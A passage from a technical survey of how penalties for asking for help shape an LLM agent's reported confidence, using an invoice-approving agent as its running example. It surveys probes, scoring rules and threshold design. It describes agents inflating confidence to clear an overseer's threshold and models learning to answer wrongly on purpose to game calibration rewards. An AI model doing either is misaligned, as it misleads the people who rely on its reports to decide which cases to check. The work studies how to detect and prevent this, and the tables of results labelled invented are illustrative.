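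Moon measured stated confidence too. Moon first told the models never to abstain, then asked how likely their answers were to be right. Nearly all gave numbers close to the maximum. When the models could abstain, they answered only 6 percentage points more often if their stated confidence was above the threshold than if it was below. Perfect compliance would give a difference of 100 points. As a separate measure of confidence, Moon asked each model in a new conversation whether its answer was correct and recorded the probabilities it gave to the two options. Moon didn't collect stated confidence again at each threshold, so the experiment can't show whether the threshold changed it.

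### Supplying the missing probability

A model might ignore the penalty for asking because it doesn't know how likely it is to be right, or because it doesn't apply the penalty to what it knows. To help separate these explanations, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, gave models the probability of being right. Their tasks resemble the invoice agent's. A model predicts a recorded human decision, such as whether a lender approved a loan, then either acts on its prediction or escalates to a human. The prompt gives the probability as the accuracy of a simple statistical rule for similar cases.

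When no penalties were stated, the models differed widely in how accurate they had to be before they would act. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time at an accuracy of about 53%, Qwen3.5-9B at 56% and GPT-5-nano at 91%. Under the invoice agent's rewards, if every error is noticed, these break-even points match penalties of 0.94, 0.88 and 0.18 per question. Developers who add a penalty of 0.2 in training may therefore start with a model that already acts as though questions carried a high penalty, or with one that already asks about as often as they want.

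DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that a wrong action costs four times as much as escalating, which makes escalation the better choice below an accuracy of 75%. The table gives the share of decisions that followed this rule:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs stated | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning, no costs stated | 61.9% | 73.2% |
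| More reasoning, costs stated | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the penalties had almost no effect on Qwen3.5-9B until it could reason at length. This may help explain Moon's results, because most of the models Moon tested gave short replies without extended reasoning. Moon notes that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the stated threshold rose, although at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they would still have scored higher by always abstaining. The evidence that models fail to respond to stated penalties is therefore strongest for small models that answer quickly.

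Models don't always follow a threshold for answering, even when they are told how likely they are to be right. Moon gave models this probability and scored their response to the threshold from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (following it exactly). The 12 main versions averaged 0.04. Two other models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored higher, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own chances of being right, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 percentage points.

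That result casts doubt on how DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured confidence. They inferred it from escalation rates rather than asking models how sure they were. They recorded how often a model escalated when given no accuracy figure, then looked up which supplied figure produced the same rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 66% of comparisons. The method assumes that a model responds to a supplied probability as it does to its own confidence, but Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 responded to the two differently.

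### Teaching a model to follow a price

Both studies also trained models on examples of the rule being followed, without a reward. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked calculations that take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the relative cost of a mistake, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice in every case except one tie, including on a type of task it hadn't seen in training.

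Without the accuracy figure in the prompt, the share of right choices fell to about 84%, and the model made up figures for the calculation. It had learned the arithmetic but still had no good estimate of its own accuracy. An invoice agent trained this way could report a baseless confidence of 0.93 and then calculate correctly from it.

Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to decide when to answer, using examples at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold it hadn't seen, where it should have answered more. Another version, trained at four thresholds, answered 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, so it had at least learned to answer more often at lower thresholds. But both versions easily lost their caution. At a threshold of 0.75, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made each of them answer about 93% of questions.

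Training can also make a model choose the same option every time. Moon's two-threshold version abstained on all 300 questions of a hard factual test at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, and Moon cites a finding that reinforcement learning can also lead a model to always abstain. By contrast, the router that Saketos and colleagues studied stopped asking altogether when a review was penalized more than an error.

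Moon's attempt to train the stated confidence of OLMo 3 failed in a different way. Two of three trained copies reported 29% confidence for about 99% of their answers. This made them less overconfident on average, but a manager couldn't use the number to decide which answers to check. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, which learned to use 14 different confidence values.

### How direct is the evidence?

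| Study | Price | Reported confidence | Separate measure of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | In training | Not measured | None |
| Saketos and colleagues | In training, at several levels | Supplied by another model | None |
| Kumar and colleagues | None | Not measured | The critic's estimate of success |
| Sin and colleagues | In training, a small loss for each extra step | A list of possible answers | Exact probabilities |
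| Moon | Mainly in the prompt, at several levels | Measured, but not at each level | The model's later judgement of its answer |
| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | Mainly in the prompt | Not measured | Inferred from decisions |
| *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* | In the prompt, at several levels | Measured | None |

None of these studies varies the penalty for asking during training and measures both reported confidence and a separate signal of belief, so the claim that such a penalty inflates reported confidence is an inference from other results. The router experiments show that a higher penalty can reduce asking and increase errors. The Confidence Game shows that a model told to pursue fees will overstate its confidence to earn them. Sin and colleagues show that training on decisions can change what an agent writes about its beliefs, although in their case it made the agent more cautious.

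The claim that a mismatched penalty leads an agent to report more confidence than it has still rests on the break-even calculation and the argument about how training compares rewards. Moon's results are at most weak evidence against this claim, because a model that doesn't respond to a penalty stated in its prompt can still respond to rewards in training. But Terven and colleagues found small effects when they trained on stated thresholds, which is a reason for caution. None of this evidence shows how much the agent would overstate its confidence.

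## How can a changed report be told from a changed belief?

Suppose that after training with a penalty for asking for help, the invoice agent reports a confidence of 0.92 on invoices it gets right 80% of the time. It is overconfident, but we can't tell why from its record alone. It may be reporting more confidence than it has, or it may have stopped asking too early and become wrongly sure. A better-chosen penalty could correct the inflated reports, but a wrongly sure agent needs more of the manager's answers.

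Telling a changed report from a changed belief requires measuring the belief, which can't be observed. In the games Sin and colleagues used, a simulator could calculate what the evidence supported. Nobody can do this for an invoice, because nobody knows exactly what the agent has learned from years of past decisions. Researchers therefore rely on substitute measures, each of which can change while the belief stays the same.

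### Answer probabilities

When a model answers with a single word, such as "pay" or "hold", researchers can record the probability it gave to that word. That probability often predicts accuracy better than the model's stated confidence. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four models that answered without reasoning first. Their answer probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for their stated confidence.

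Answer probability lost its advantage over stated confidence in models that reason before answering. Such a model has usually settled on an answer before writing it, so the answer's probability is close to 1 even if doubts came up during the reasoning. Stated confidence was the better guide in four of the seven comparisons that Kumaran could make. Reinforcement learning can cause a similar problem by concentrating a model's probability on fewer answers.

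Treating the answer probability as the number an honest model would report is also risky. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared answer probability with reported confidence in 30 open models on eight classification tasks. Across individual questions, the correlation averaged only 0.135. The correlation was higher, at 0.48, for averages across whole tasks and models, but it disappeared among models tuned to follow instructions. In those models, both numbers were usually near the top of the scale, which left little variation to compare.

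A reported confidence of 0.92 beside an answer probability of 0.75 is weak evidence that a penalty for requesting help changed the report, since gaps like this are common in models that have never faced such a penalty. The relevant test is whether the gap grows when the penalty increases.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, which doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. Frequent disagreement is a good sign of doubt, but agreement is harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues tested whether agreement across ten samples could pick out the wrong answers among those to which post-trained models gave a probability of at least 0.95. It hardly beat chance, with an AUROC of 0.535 for one model and 0.516 for another. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) cites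 a finding that GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on a set of very hard science questions even when more than 80% of its answers agreed.

These results show that agreement is a poor guide to accuracy, but not that it is a poor guide to belief. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times may be sure of it. But agreement measures how consistently the agent chooses, not how confident it is. An agent that has learned to always take the likelier action will give ten identical answers even when its belief is only 0.6. Agreement can also be too low. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models that reasoned first could be underconfident by this measure, because their most common answer was almost always right even though many samples differed from it.

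### The model's judgement of its own answer

A third approach is to show the model its own answer in a new conversation and ask how likely that answer is to be right. Nothing in that conversation rewards a high number. But training may also have changed how the model makes this estimate.

Kumaran's main experiment suggests that such judgements partly reflect whether the model will choose to give its answer. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence without knowing what would come next. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. For the models that didn't reason first, Kumaran also removed the part of the rating that answer probabilities could explain. The remainder still predicted the choice (a median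 AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49).

On this reading, stated confidence partly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer. Penalizing requests for help rewards an agent for standing by its answers, so it could raise the confidence the agent reports even in a separate conversation, with no change in the evidence behind it. This is a conjecture, because Kumaran didn't train any models, but it fits Sin and colleagues' finding that rewarding cautious decisions also made written beliefs more cautious.

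### Probes

A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict something from a model's internal activity. Probes often recover information that the model doesn't report. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested the small model Gemma 3 4B on trivia questions and measured an AUROC of 0.554 for stated confidence, 0.701 for a measure based on answer probabilities and up to 0.837 for a probe. The model had stated close to maximum confidence for nearly every answer.

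Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, compared how models encode accuracy and stated confidence. They trained one probe to predict, from a model's activity before it began to answer, how often it would get a question right, and another to predict the confidence it would state. Each probe picks out a direction in the model's internal activity. The cosine similarity between the two directions stayed below 0.04 at every layer, on a scale where 1 means the directions are the same and 0 means they are at right angles.

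Two directions chosen at random in a space with thousands of dimensions would also be nearly at right angles, so the result means the two signals are largely unrelated. Miao and Ungar confirmed this with a stricter check, in which the stated-confidence probe kept at least 96% of its predictive power after they removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy.

Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to correct the models' stated confidence. For each question, the probe estimated the model's chance of answering correctly, and they added a pattern to the model's activity that pushed its stated confidence towards that estimate. On mathematics problems, calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B. The models were all small, and the questions all had checkable answers.

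### Did the model really know?

Miao and Ungar conclude that the models have the knowledge but fail to read it out, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They trained the accuracy probe on records of which answers were right, and the model never had those records. The probe shows that someone who has them can extract an estimate of accuracy from the model's activity, possibly by recognizing hard types of question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, warns that later layers may never use what a probe finds.

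*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested this for a probe that reads whether a statement is true. The researchers split the activity of Gemma-2-9B into thousands of components called features, and removed selected ones while the model labelled statements true or false under instructions to deceive. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Features that mattered mainly to the probe therefore affected behaviour somewhat, but much less than their importance to the probe would suggest. The study tested one probe in one model, and that probe read truth rather than confidence.

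To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether behaviour changes. Kumaran and colleagues did this by adding a confidence pattern to Gemma 3's activity, which changed how often it declined to answer. They estimated that about 67% of the effect came from confidence shifting from declining to the real answers, and about 26% from a change in how the model turned a given confidence into a decision. When an agent is penalized for asking for help, the difference between a changed belief and a greater tolerance for risk resembles the difference between these two effects.

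The split is not entirely clear, however, because Kumaran and colleagues counted the probability of choosing "decline" as part of the confidence shift. Part of the 67% is therefore the behaviour it is meant to explain. Another of their results is evidence against the idea that the model used hidden information about correctness to decide when to decline. After they accounted for answer probabilities and stated confidence, the remaining information about correctness in the model's activity did not predict when it declined (AUROC 0.51).

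Training can still change how a model uses its information. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. Probes could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models didn't use this information in their answers until post-training. In a separate experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about who wrote news articles to a model's training data. The model's judgements improved on newspapers and textbooks but were reversed on chats. A modest training signal can evidently change how a model uses what it represents, and penalizing requests for help might similarly change the confidence it reports.

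### A test for query prices

No single measure is enough, so a test should combine several and compare agents that differ only in the penalty for asking for help during training. Developers could train copies of one invoice agent with penalties of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, using the same data, the same confidence threshold of 0.9 for asking, and a check on every action. An agent that acts after reporting confidence below 0.9 would lose a further 0.3, so it could still take a risk openly, but it would get more reward by inflating its report.

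If every error is noticed, the copy trained with a penalty of 0.1 should under-report its confidence on some invoices, the copy trained with 0.2 should have no reason to misreport, and the copy trained with 0.6 should inflate its reports when its belief is between 0.70 and 0.90. If training simply favoured confident wording, reports would rise in all three. A penalty of zero would make a poor baseline, because an agent that can ask without penalty gains by under-reporting whenever it has any doubt.

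Each copy then handles the same past invoices, on which the manager has already ruled:

1. The copy states the action it would take, in a conversation that doesn't mention queries. Developers record whether it is right, even on invoices the copy would later ask about.
2. They read an internal signal at the same point. In Kumaran and colleagues' study, probabilities recorded after GPT-4o had been told a threshold already reflected that threshold.
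3. They show the copy its chosen action in two new conversations and ask for its confidence. In one, the number only goes into a log. In the other, a number below 0.9 calls for a query.
4. In the second conversation, the copy goes on to act or ask.

Fixing the action in advance avoids a problem Arghal and colleagues had in the Confidence Game, where accuracy fell while reported confidence rose.

Developers should train the probe that reads the internal signal once, on the starting agent, and apply it unchanged to every copy. A new probe trained on each copy's right and wrong answers would track accuracy, so it would read about 0.8 even in a copy that had become wrongly sure. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) gives some support for reusing one probe, since it found that the direction for truthfulness stayed much the same through post-training and that probes trained on a base model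 still worked afterwards. Developers would need to check that this also holds for confidence. They could add the probe's direction to each copy's activity and see whether the copy asks for help less often. If nothing changes, the copy doesn't use that signal.

### Reading the results

Here are invented results for 1,000 invoices from suppliers on which the starting agent was right about 80% of the time:

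| | Copy trained at 0.2 | Copy trained at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen actions that were right | 80% | 81% |
| Internal signal, as a probability | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Average report, log only | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Average report, query at stake | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Reports from 0.90 to 0.93, query at stake | 4% | 71% |
| Asked the manager | 94% | 12% |
| Acted after reporting less than 0.9 | 1% | 2% |

These results would indicate inflation. The copy trained at 0.6 asks far less, but it is hardly more accurate, and its internal signal has hardly moved. It reports 0.08 more when the number decides whether it must ask, on the same invoices and with the same chosen actions. The other three responses to a price would have left different traces:

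- If the copy had learned the manager's rules, its accuracy would have risen along with its reports, to around 91%.
- If it had become more willing to take risks, its reports would have stayed near 0.80, and it would have acted on most invoices despite reporting less than 0.9.
- If it had become wrongly sure, the internal signal and both reports would have risen to about 0.91 while accuracy stayed at 80%.

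Real results could be harder to interpret. Suppose both reports rose to 0.91 but the internal signal stayed at 0.81. The copy might have learned to inflate its reports everywhere, including in the log, or it might have become overconfident in a way the old probe can't detect. Developers could look for further evidence by stating different penalties for errors and seeing when the copy switches from acting to asking for help. But this would work only with a model that responds to stated penalties, and the models Wang and colleagues tested hardly did.

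### Reports just above the threshold

In the invented results, 71% of the second copy's reports fall between 0.90 and 0.93. This bunching suggests a changed report, because a false belief would give the agent no reason to stop just past the manager's threshold. Bunching also lowers the accuracy of reports just above the threshold. Invoices reported at 0.88 might be right 88% of the time, but those reported at 0.91 only 81% of the time, because the agent raised many of them from below the threshold.

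Models also favour certain numbers for reasons unrelated to any threshold. Zhang and colleagues found that smaller base models' scores were often concentrated at 8 or 10 out of 10. A cluster at 0.90 could have a similar cause. Developers could test this by training more copies with thresholds of 0.87 and 0.93. The cluster would move with the threshold if the threshold caused it, and otherwise stay at 0.90.

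Reports can be dishonest even if they don't bunch just above the threshold. An agent avoids the penalty for asking for help whether it reports 0.91 or 1.00, so reports should bunch there only if something else, such as a penalty for inaccurate confidence, keeps them close to the agent's belief.

### How many outcomes does the test need?

Inflation of 0.10 is fairly easy to detect, but smaller amounts quickly become expensive. Each outcome is simply right or wrong, so the share of right actions varies by chance. If the true accuracy is p, the typical size of this error over n invoices is √(p(1 − p)/n). Detecting inflation half as large requires an error half as large, and therefore four times as many outcomes. For an 80% chance of detecting inflation of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, the number needed is about

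n = 7.84 × p(1 − p)/δ².

With p at 0.8, this gives:

| Inflation | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 125 |
| 0.05 | 500 |
| 0.02 | 3,100 |
| 0.01 | 12,500 |

Inflation is harder to detect when the sample includes invoices on which the agent has no reason to inflate its confidence. If only a fifth of invoices are borderline, inflation of 0.10 on those averages out to 0.02 across the whole sample, and detecting that average takes roughly 3,000 outcomes. Testing the borderline invoices alone takes 125 outcomes, which developers could get from 625 invoices.

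Comparing a copy's two reports on the same invoice requires even fewer invoices, because both reports concern the same action, so its outcome cancels out. If the difference between the reports typically varies by 0.1 from one invoice to the next, about 200 invoices are enough to detect an average difference of 0.02. This comparison can show that the report depends on what is at stake, but determining which report is closer to the truth requires outcomes.

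Developers would need to train several copies at each penalty, because copies trained in the same way can turn out differently, as Moon's did. A difference between one copy trained at a penalty of 0.2 and one trained at 0.6 could be due to chance, and using more invoices wouldn't rule that out.

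## Can paying for accuracy keep the report honest?

Detecting inflated confidence takes many checked outcomes. Developers who have them can also use them in training, by rewarding the agent for accurate confidence with a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. This works fairly well when the report has no other consequences. But if the report also decides whether the agent has to ask for help, the reward for accuracy has to outweigh what the agent gains by not asking. For the invoice agent, that reward may have to be very large.

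### Accuracy payments on their own

Damani and colleagues add a Brier term to the usual right-or-wrong reward, a method they call reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence r. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − r)² and a wrong one earns −r². If the model's belief is p, its average reward is

p² − (r − p)².

As with the Brier score alone, the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its true confidence, p. That expected reward is p², which rises with p, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

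Qwen2.5-7B was trained on questions that require combining several documents, some of which had been removed. Its calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the same model trained only on correctness. AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, while accuracy was about the same (62.1% against 63.0%). In mathematics, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six datasets outside its training, the question-answering model had a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 for training on correctness alone.

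The RLCR model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number, but the reward mattered more than the analysis. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same analysis reduced its error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09.

In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) used the logarithmic score, which gives a reward of ln r for a right answer and ln(1 − r) for a wrong one, where r is the model's reported probability of being right. The model writes its answer first, and training treats that answer as fixed and adjusts only the confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. On trivia questions, this cut the calibration error of Llama-3-8B from 0.346 to 0.023 and left accuracy at 63.1%. The trained model was also better calibrated on medical exam questions (0.115 against 0.448), but not on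 common-sense questions (0.293 against 0.282).

### When a large payment rewards failure

Developers can't make the report honest just by giving more weight to its accuracy. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that a model can get a perfect score for accurate confidence by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting a confidence of 0.

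Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the Brier term has weight k. An honest attempt earns p − kp(1 − p) on average, while deliberate failure earns exactly 0. Failing on purpose is therefore better whenever

p < 1 − 1/k.

With a weight of 1, as in RLCR, the model never gains by failing on purpose. With a weight of 2, it gains by failing whenever it believes its chance of being right is below 0.5, and with a weight of 20, whenever it believes that chance is below 0.95. If the logarithmic score is added to the same right-or-wrong reward, the model also gains by failing when it believes the chance is below about 0.65.

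Tan and colleagues found that models sometimes learn this. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with a Brier weight of 2 on questions with some of the source documents missing. Compared with training on correctness alone, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. On one set of mathematics problems it fell almost to zero, and on another it barely changed. Some responses were "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. When the reward consisted only of the Brier score, with nothing for correct answers, accuracy was close to zero on nearly every dataset they tried.

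An agent that handles invoices could fail on purpose by proposing to pay a supplier twice and reporting a confidence of 0. The manager would still see the invoice, but without the agent's best guess.

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, worry about a milder version of this problem in agents that search for information. Even with a Brier weight of 1, a right answer reported at 0 earns the same as a wrong answer reported at 0. Their alternative pays at least 1 for any right answer and at most 0 for any wrong one:

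- right: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − r)²)
- wrong: −β₂r²

In experiments with three small models, rewards of this general kind cut calibration error by up to 68%, and this version kept accuracy competitive. But a model with belief p maximizes its expected reward by reporting pβ₁/(pβ₁ + (1 − p)β₂), which equals p for every belief only if the two weights, β₁ and β₂, are equal. If β₁ were twice β₂, a model with a belief of 0.8 would do best to report 0.89.

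### Does calibration reduce accuracy?

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* argues that using a single reward for accuracy and calibration makes the two interfere with each other. Right answers tend to come with higher confidence, so reinforcing them also raises confidence. If the model is already overconfident, calibration requires lowering its confidence, so the two updates conflict.

This doesn't contradict the RLCR guarantee, which is about the best final policy and not the steps that lead to it. The argument also holds accuracy fixed when deriving the calibration update, even though getting more answers right also narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy. So it doesn't show that accuracy and calibration must conflict.

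The proposed solution, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), separately trains the words of the answer on correctness and the confidence number on calibration. On average across five mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B got 60.8% right with DCPO and 56.5% with RLCR, with similar calibration errors (0.128 and 0.139). Without this separation, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its calibration error doubled.

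Separating the two rewards also removes the incentive to fail on purpose, because the accuracy score no longer affects the answer. Fixing the answer first, as Bani-Harouni and colleagues did, has the same effect.

However, DCPO's reward for confidence is not a proper scoring rule, as Tan and colleagues note, so an agent can sometimes score better by reporting a confidence that differs from its belief. The reward penalizes the distance between the reported confidence and a target that combines the model's success rate on the question with whether this particular answer was right. Suppose the two count equally, and an agent is right 80% of the time but can't tell which of its answers are wrong. The target is then 0.9 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. Reporting 0.9 misses the target by 0.1 on average, while reporting 0.8 misses by 0.16. The agent therefore does best to report 0.9, exactly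 the manager's threshold, on invoices where its belief is 0.8.

### Reports that stay bunched

A reward can only teach a model to prefer confidence reports that it produces during training. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers from three models before any calibration training. Fewer than 5% of the confidence reports were below 0.5, even though many of the answers were wrong.

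Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR did not remove the bunching. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. It had mostly moved its reports from one common value to another.

The reason is that the push training gives to each possible report is proportional to how often the model makes it. If a model makes report i with probability πᵢ, the push is

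πᵢ × (reward for report i − average reward).

Suppose an agent's belief is 0.6, but it reports 0.95 on 99% of such invoices and 0.6 on the other 1%. The honest report of 0.6 scores 0.12 better under the Brier score, but the push towards it is only about 0.001. If the agent made the two reports equally often, the push would be about 25 times as strong.

To spread the reports out, Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on its own answers, with confidence values they had adjusted to match its success rate and balanced across the scale. They then applied each reward. The table shows averages over eight mathematics tests and eight tests in other subjects:

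| Training | Accuracy, mathematics | Calibration error, mathematics | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.469 |
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.515 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.312 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 65.6% | 0.169 | 0.240 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 0.324 |
| Fine-tuning, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.182 |
| Fine-tuning, then Rewarding Doubt | 67.6% | 0.143 | 0.189 |
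| Fine-tuning, then DCPO | 64.8% | 0.104 | 0.173 |

All three rewards helped even without the extra fine-tuning, and none made the model less accurate than training on correctness alone did. That result is evidence against a general conflict between accuracy and calibration, since *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* used the same model and training problems.

In all these experiments, though, the reported number affected nothing except the accuracy payment. The model had no query to avoid.

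### A report with two payoffs

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies an expert who cares about the decision that follows from a forecast. In one example, a mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall if rain is likely enough, and the weather forecaster she asks is related to the hall's owner. The forecaster's payoff is the score for accuracy plus the benefit from the mayor's decision. Under a proper scoring rule, an honest forecast maximizes the expected score, but not necessarily the total payoff.

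Boutilier's solution is to pay the expert a proper score minus whatever the decision is worth to the expert, so that the expert's stake in the decision cancels out. If the query penalty is the invoice agent's only reason to avoid asking, applying this solution would mean giving back the 0.2 each time it asks. The agent would then report honestly, and the manager's threshold of 0.9 would send her the right invoices. But the developers could get the same result by not penalizing queries at all.

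Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, consider an overseer who can't cancel the agent's stake and can only choose how to act on its report. In their model, the agent chooses r to maximize

−b(r − p)² + g q(r),

where b is the weight on accuracy, g is what the agent gains by not having to ask, and q(r) is the chance that the overseer lets it act after a report of r. The first term is the average Brier penalty, leaving out the part that the report doesn't affect.

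Raising the report slightly increases the accuracy penalty at a rate of 2b(r − p) and the expected gain from acting at a rate of g q′(r), where q′ is the slope of the overseer's rule. At the agent's best report, the two rates are equal, so r − p = (g/2b) q′(r). If the inflation is small, it is approximately

(g/2b) q′(p).

Inflation therefore grows with the agent's stake and with the steepness of the rule, and shrinks as the weight on accuracy grows.

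Suppose g is 0.2, b is 1, and the chance of being left to act equals the report. The slope is then 1 everywhere, and the agent reports 0.1 more than its belief whenever that belief is below 0.9. Anyone who knows this can subtract 0.1 from the report to recover the belief. But the rule is poor for the manager, because it lets the agent act 60% of the time when its belief is 0.5.

A rule that separates good cases from bad ones has to change sharply at some level of reported confidence. Suppose the manager lets the agent act whenever it reports at least 0.9. An agent with a belief of 0.89 can gain 0.2 by adding 0.01 to its report, which lowers its expected reward for accuracy by only 0.0001 if b is 1. To stop this, she has to demand a report so high that an agent with a belief of 0.89 would lose more by exaggerating than it would gain by acting. But an agent with a belief of 0.91 must then exaggerate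 too, or she will make it ask about an invoice it should handle alone. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no rule can both separate the cases perfectly and keep every report honest.

### Raising the threshold

An overseer who can predict the exaggeration can allow for it. Lovén and Tarkoma give an example in which the overseer's break-even is 0.4 and g/b is 0.09. She sets the threshold at the report where an agent with a belief of exactly 0.4 would lose as much accuracy payment as it gains by acting:

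b(t − 0.4)² = g, so t = 0.4 + √0.09 = 0.7.

Agents with different beliefs then respond as follows, with the penalty expressed as a multiple of b:

| Belief | Penalty for reporting 0.7 | Gain from acting | Best report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.1225 | 0.09 | 0.35 | Asks |
| 0.45 | 0.0625 | 0.09 | 0.70 | Acts |
| 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.70 | Acts |
| 0.80 | Not needed | 0.09 | 0.80 | Acts |

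Every agent with a belief above 0.4 acts and every agent with a belief below it asks, just as they would if the overseer could see their beliefs. The threshold doesn't depend on how common each belief is, so she doesn't need to know how many hard cases to expect. She can also replace the sudden jump with a chance of acting that rises gradually to 1 at a report of 0.7. This works if the rise is steep enough, but it means deciding some cases at random.

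### The invoice agent

If the invoice agent bears the full loss from its errors, a penalty of 0.2 per request for help gives it no reason to misreport its confidence to cross the manager's threshold, even without a reward for accuracy. Adding a reward of any size then gives it a reason to report its exact confidence.

The harder case is an agent that loses 0.2 per query and nothing for its errors. Acting is then worth 0.2 more to it than asking, whatever its belief. With a Brier weight of 1, it would raise its report to 0.9 whenever its belief was above 0.45. Even if the manager demanded a report of 1, the agent would give it whenever its belief was above 0.55.

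There isn't enough room between 0.9 and 1 for the method to work at that weight. The threshold has to be 0.9 + √(0.2/b), and it can't exceed 1. So b(0.1)² must be at least 0.2, and b at least 20:

| Brier weight (b) | Threshold needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 (impossible) |
| 5 | 1.10 (impossible) |
| 20 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.92 |

With a weight of 20, the agent loses 20 if it reports a confidence of 1 and is wrong, which is ten times the manager's loss from the error.

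The logarithmic score needs less weight, because its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as the report approaches 1. With a weight of 1, the threshold t has to satisfy

0.9 ln(0.9/t) + 0.1 ln(0.1/(1 − t)) = 0.2,

which gives t ≈ 0.9945. An agent with a belief of 0.85 would lose about 0.36 on average by reporting that much, more than the 0.2 it would save, so it asks. An agent with a belief of 0.95 would lose only 0.07, so it exaggerates and acts. A wrong action after a report of 0.9945 costs the agent 5.2.

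That threshold requires a finer scale than many models use. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' scale, for example, has no values between 0.9 and 1. If the agent reports to two decimal places and the manager sets the threshold at 0.99, the agent will act whenever its belief is above about 0.88, which may be close enough.

Lovén and Tarkoma treat the agent's proposed action as fixed, but a trained agent also chooses its action. Because this agent earns nothing for being right, it could protect its accuracy score by proposing something absurd and reporting a confidence of 0, as the models did in the experiments by Tan and colleagues. To use a raised threshold, developers would therefore need to fix the action before the agent reports its confidence, or train the action and the reported confidence on separate rewards.

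### What happens to the number

The raised threshold sends the manager the right invoices, but she can no longer read the agent's report as a probability. Under the logarithmic score, the agent reports 0.9945 for every belief from 0.9 to 0.9945. If its beliefs are spread evenly over that range, it will be wrong on about 5% of these invoices, while its reports imply an error rate of about 0.5%. No correction can recover the separate beliefs, because the agent reports the same number for all of them.

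Lovén and Tarkoma argue that this does no harm if the report is used only to decide who acts. It matters when someone else relies on the number, such as a clinician reading a triage score or an insurer setting a premium. If an accountant in the office used reported confidence to estimate the company's losses from wrong payments, she would set aside about a tenth of the money she needs.

They also show that the overseer can get an honest number if she can charge the agent exactly g each time it acts without asking, which has the same effect on the agent's incentives as Boutilier's refund. This charge wouldn't improve her decisions, because the raised threshold already sends her the right cases. So she has to choose between charging for queries and having a number that other people can use.

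### An agent that doesn't fully optimize

The raised threshold works only if the agent exaggerates exactly as much as the theory predicts. Suppose the agent's beliefs are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, and the manager wants it to ask about 80% of invoices. If she raises the threshold to 0.9945 but the agent reports honestly, it will ask about 99%.

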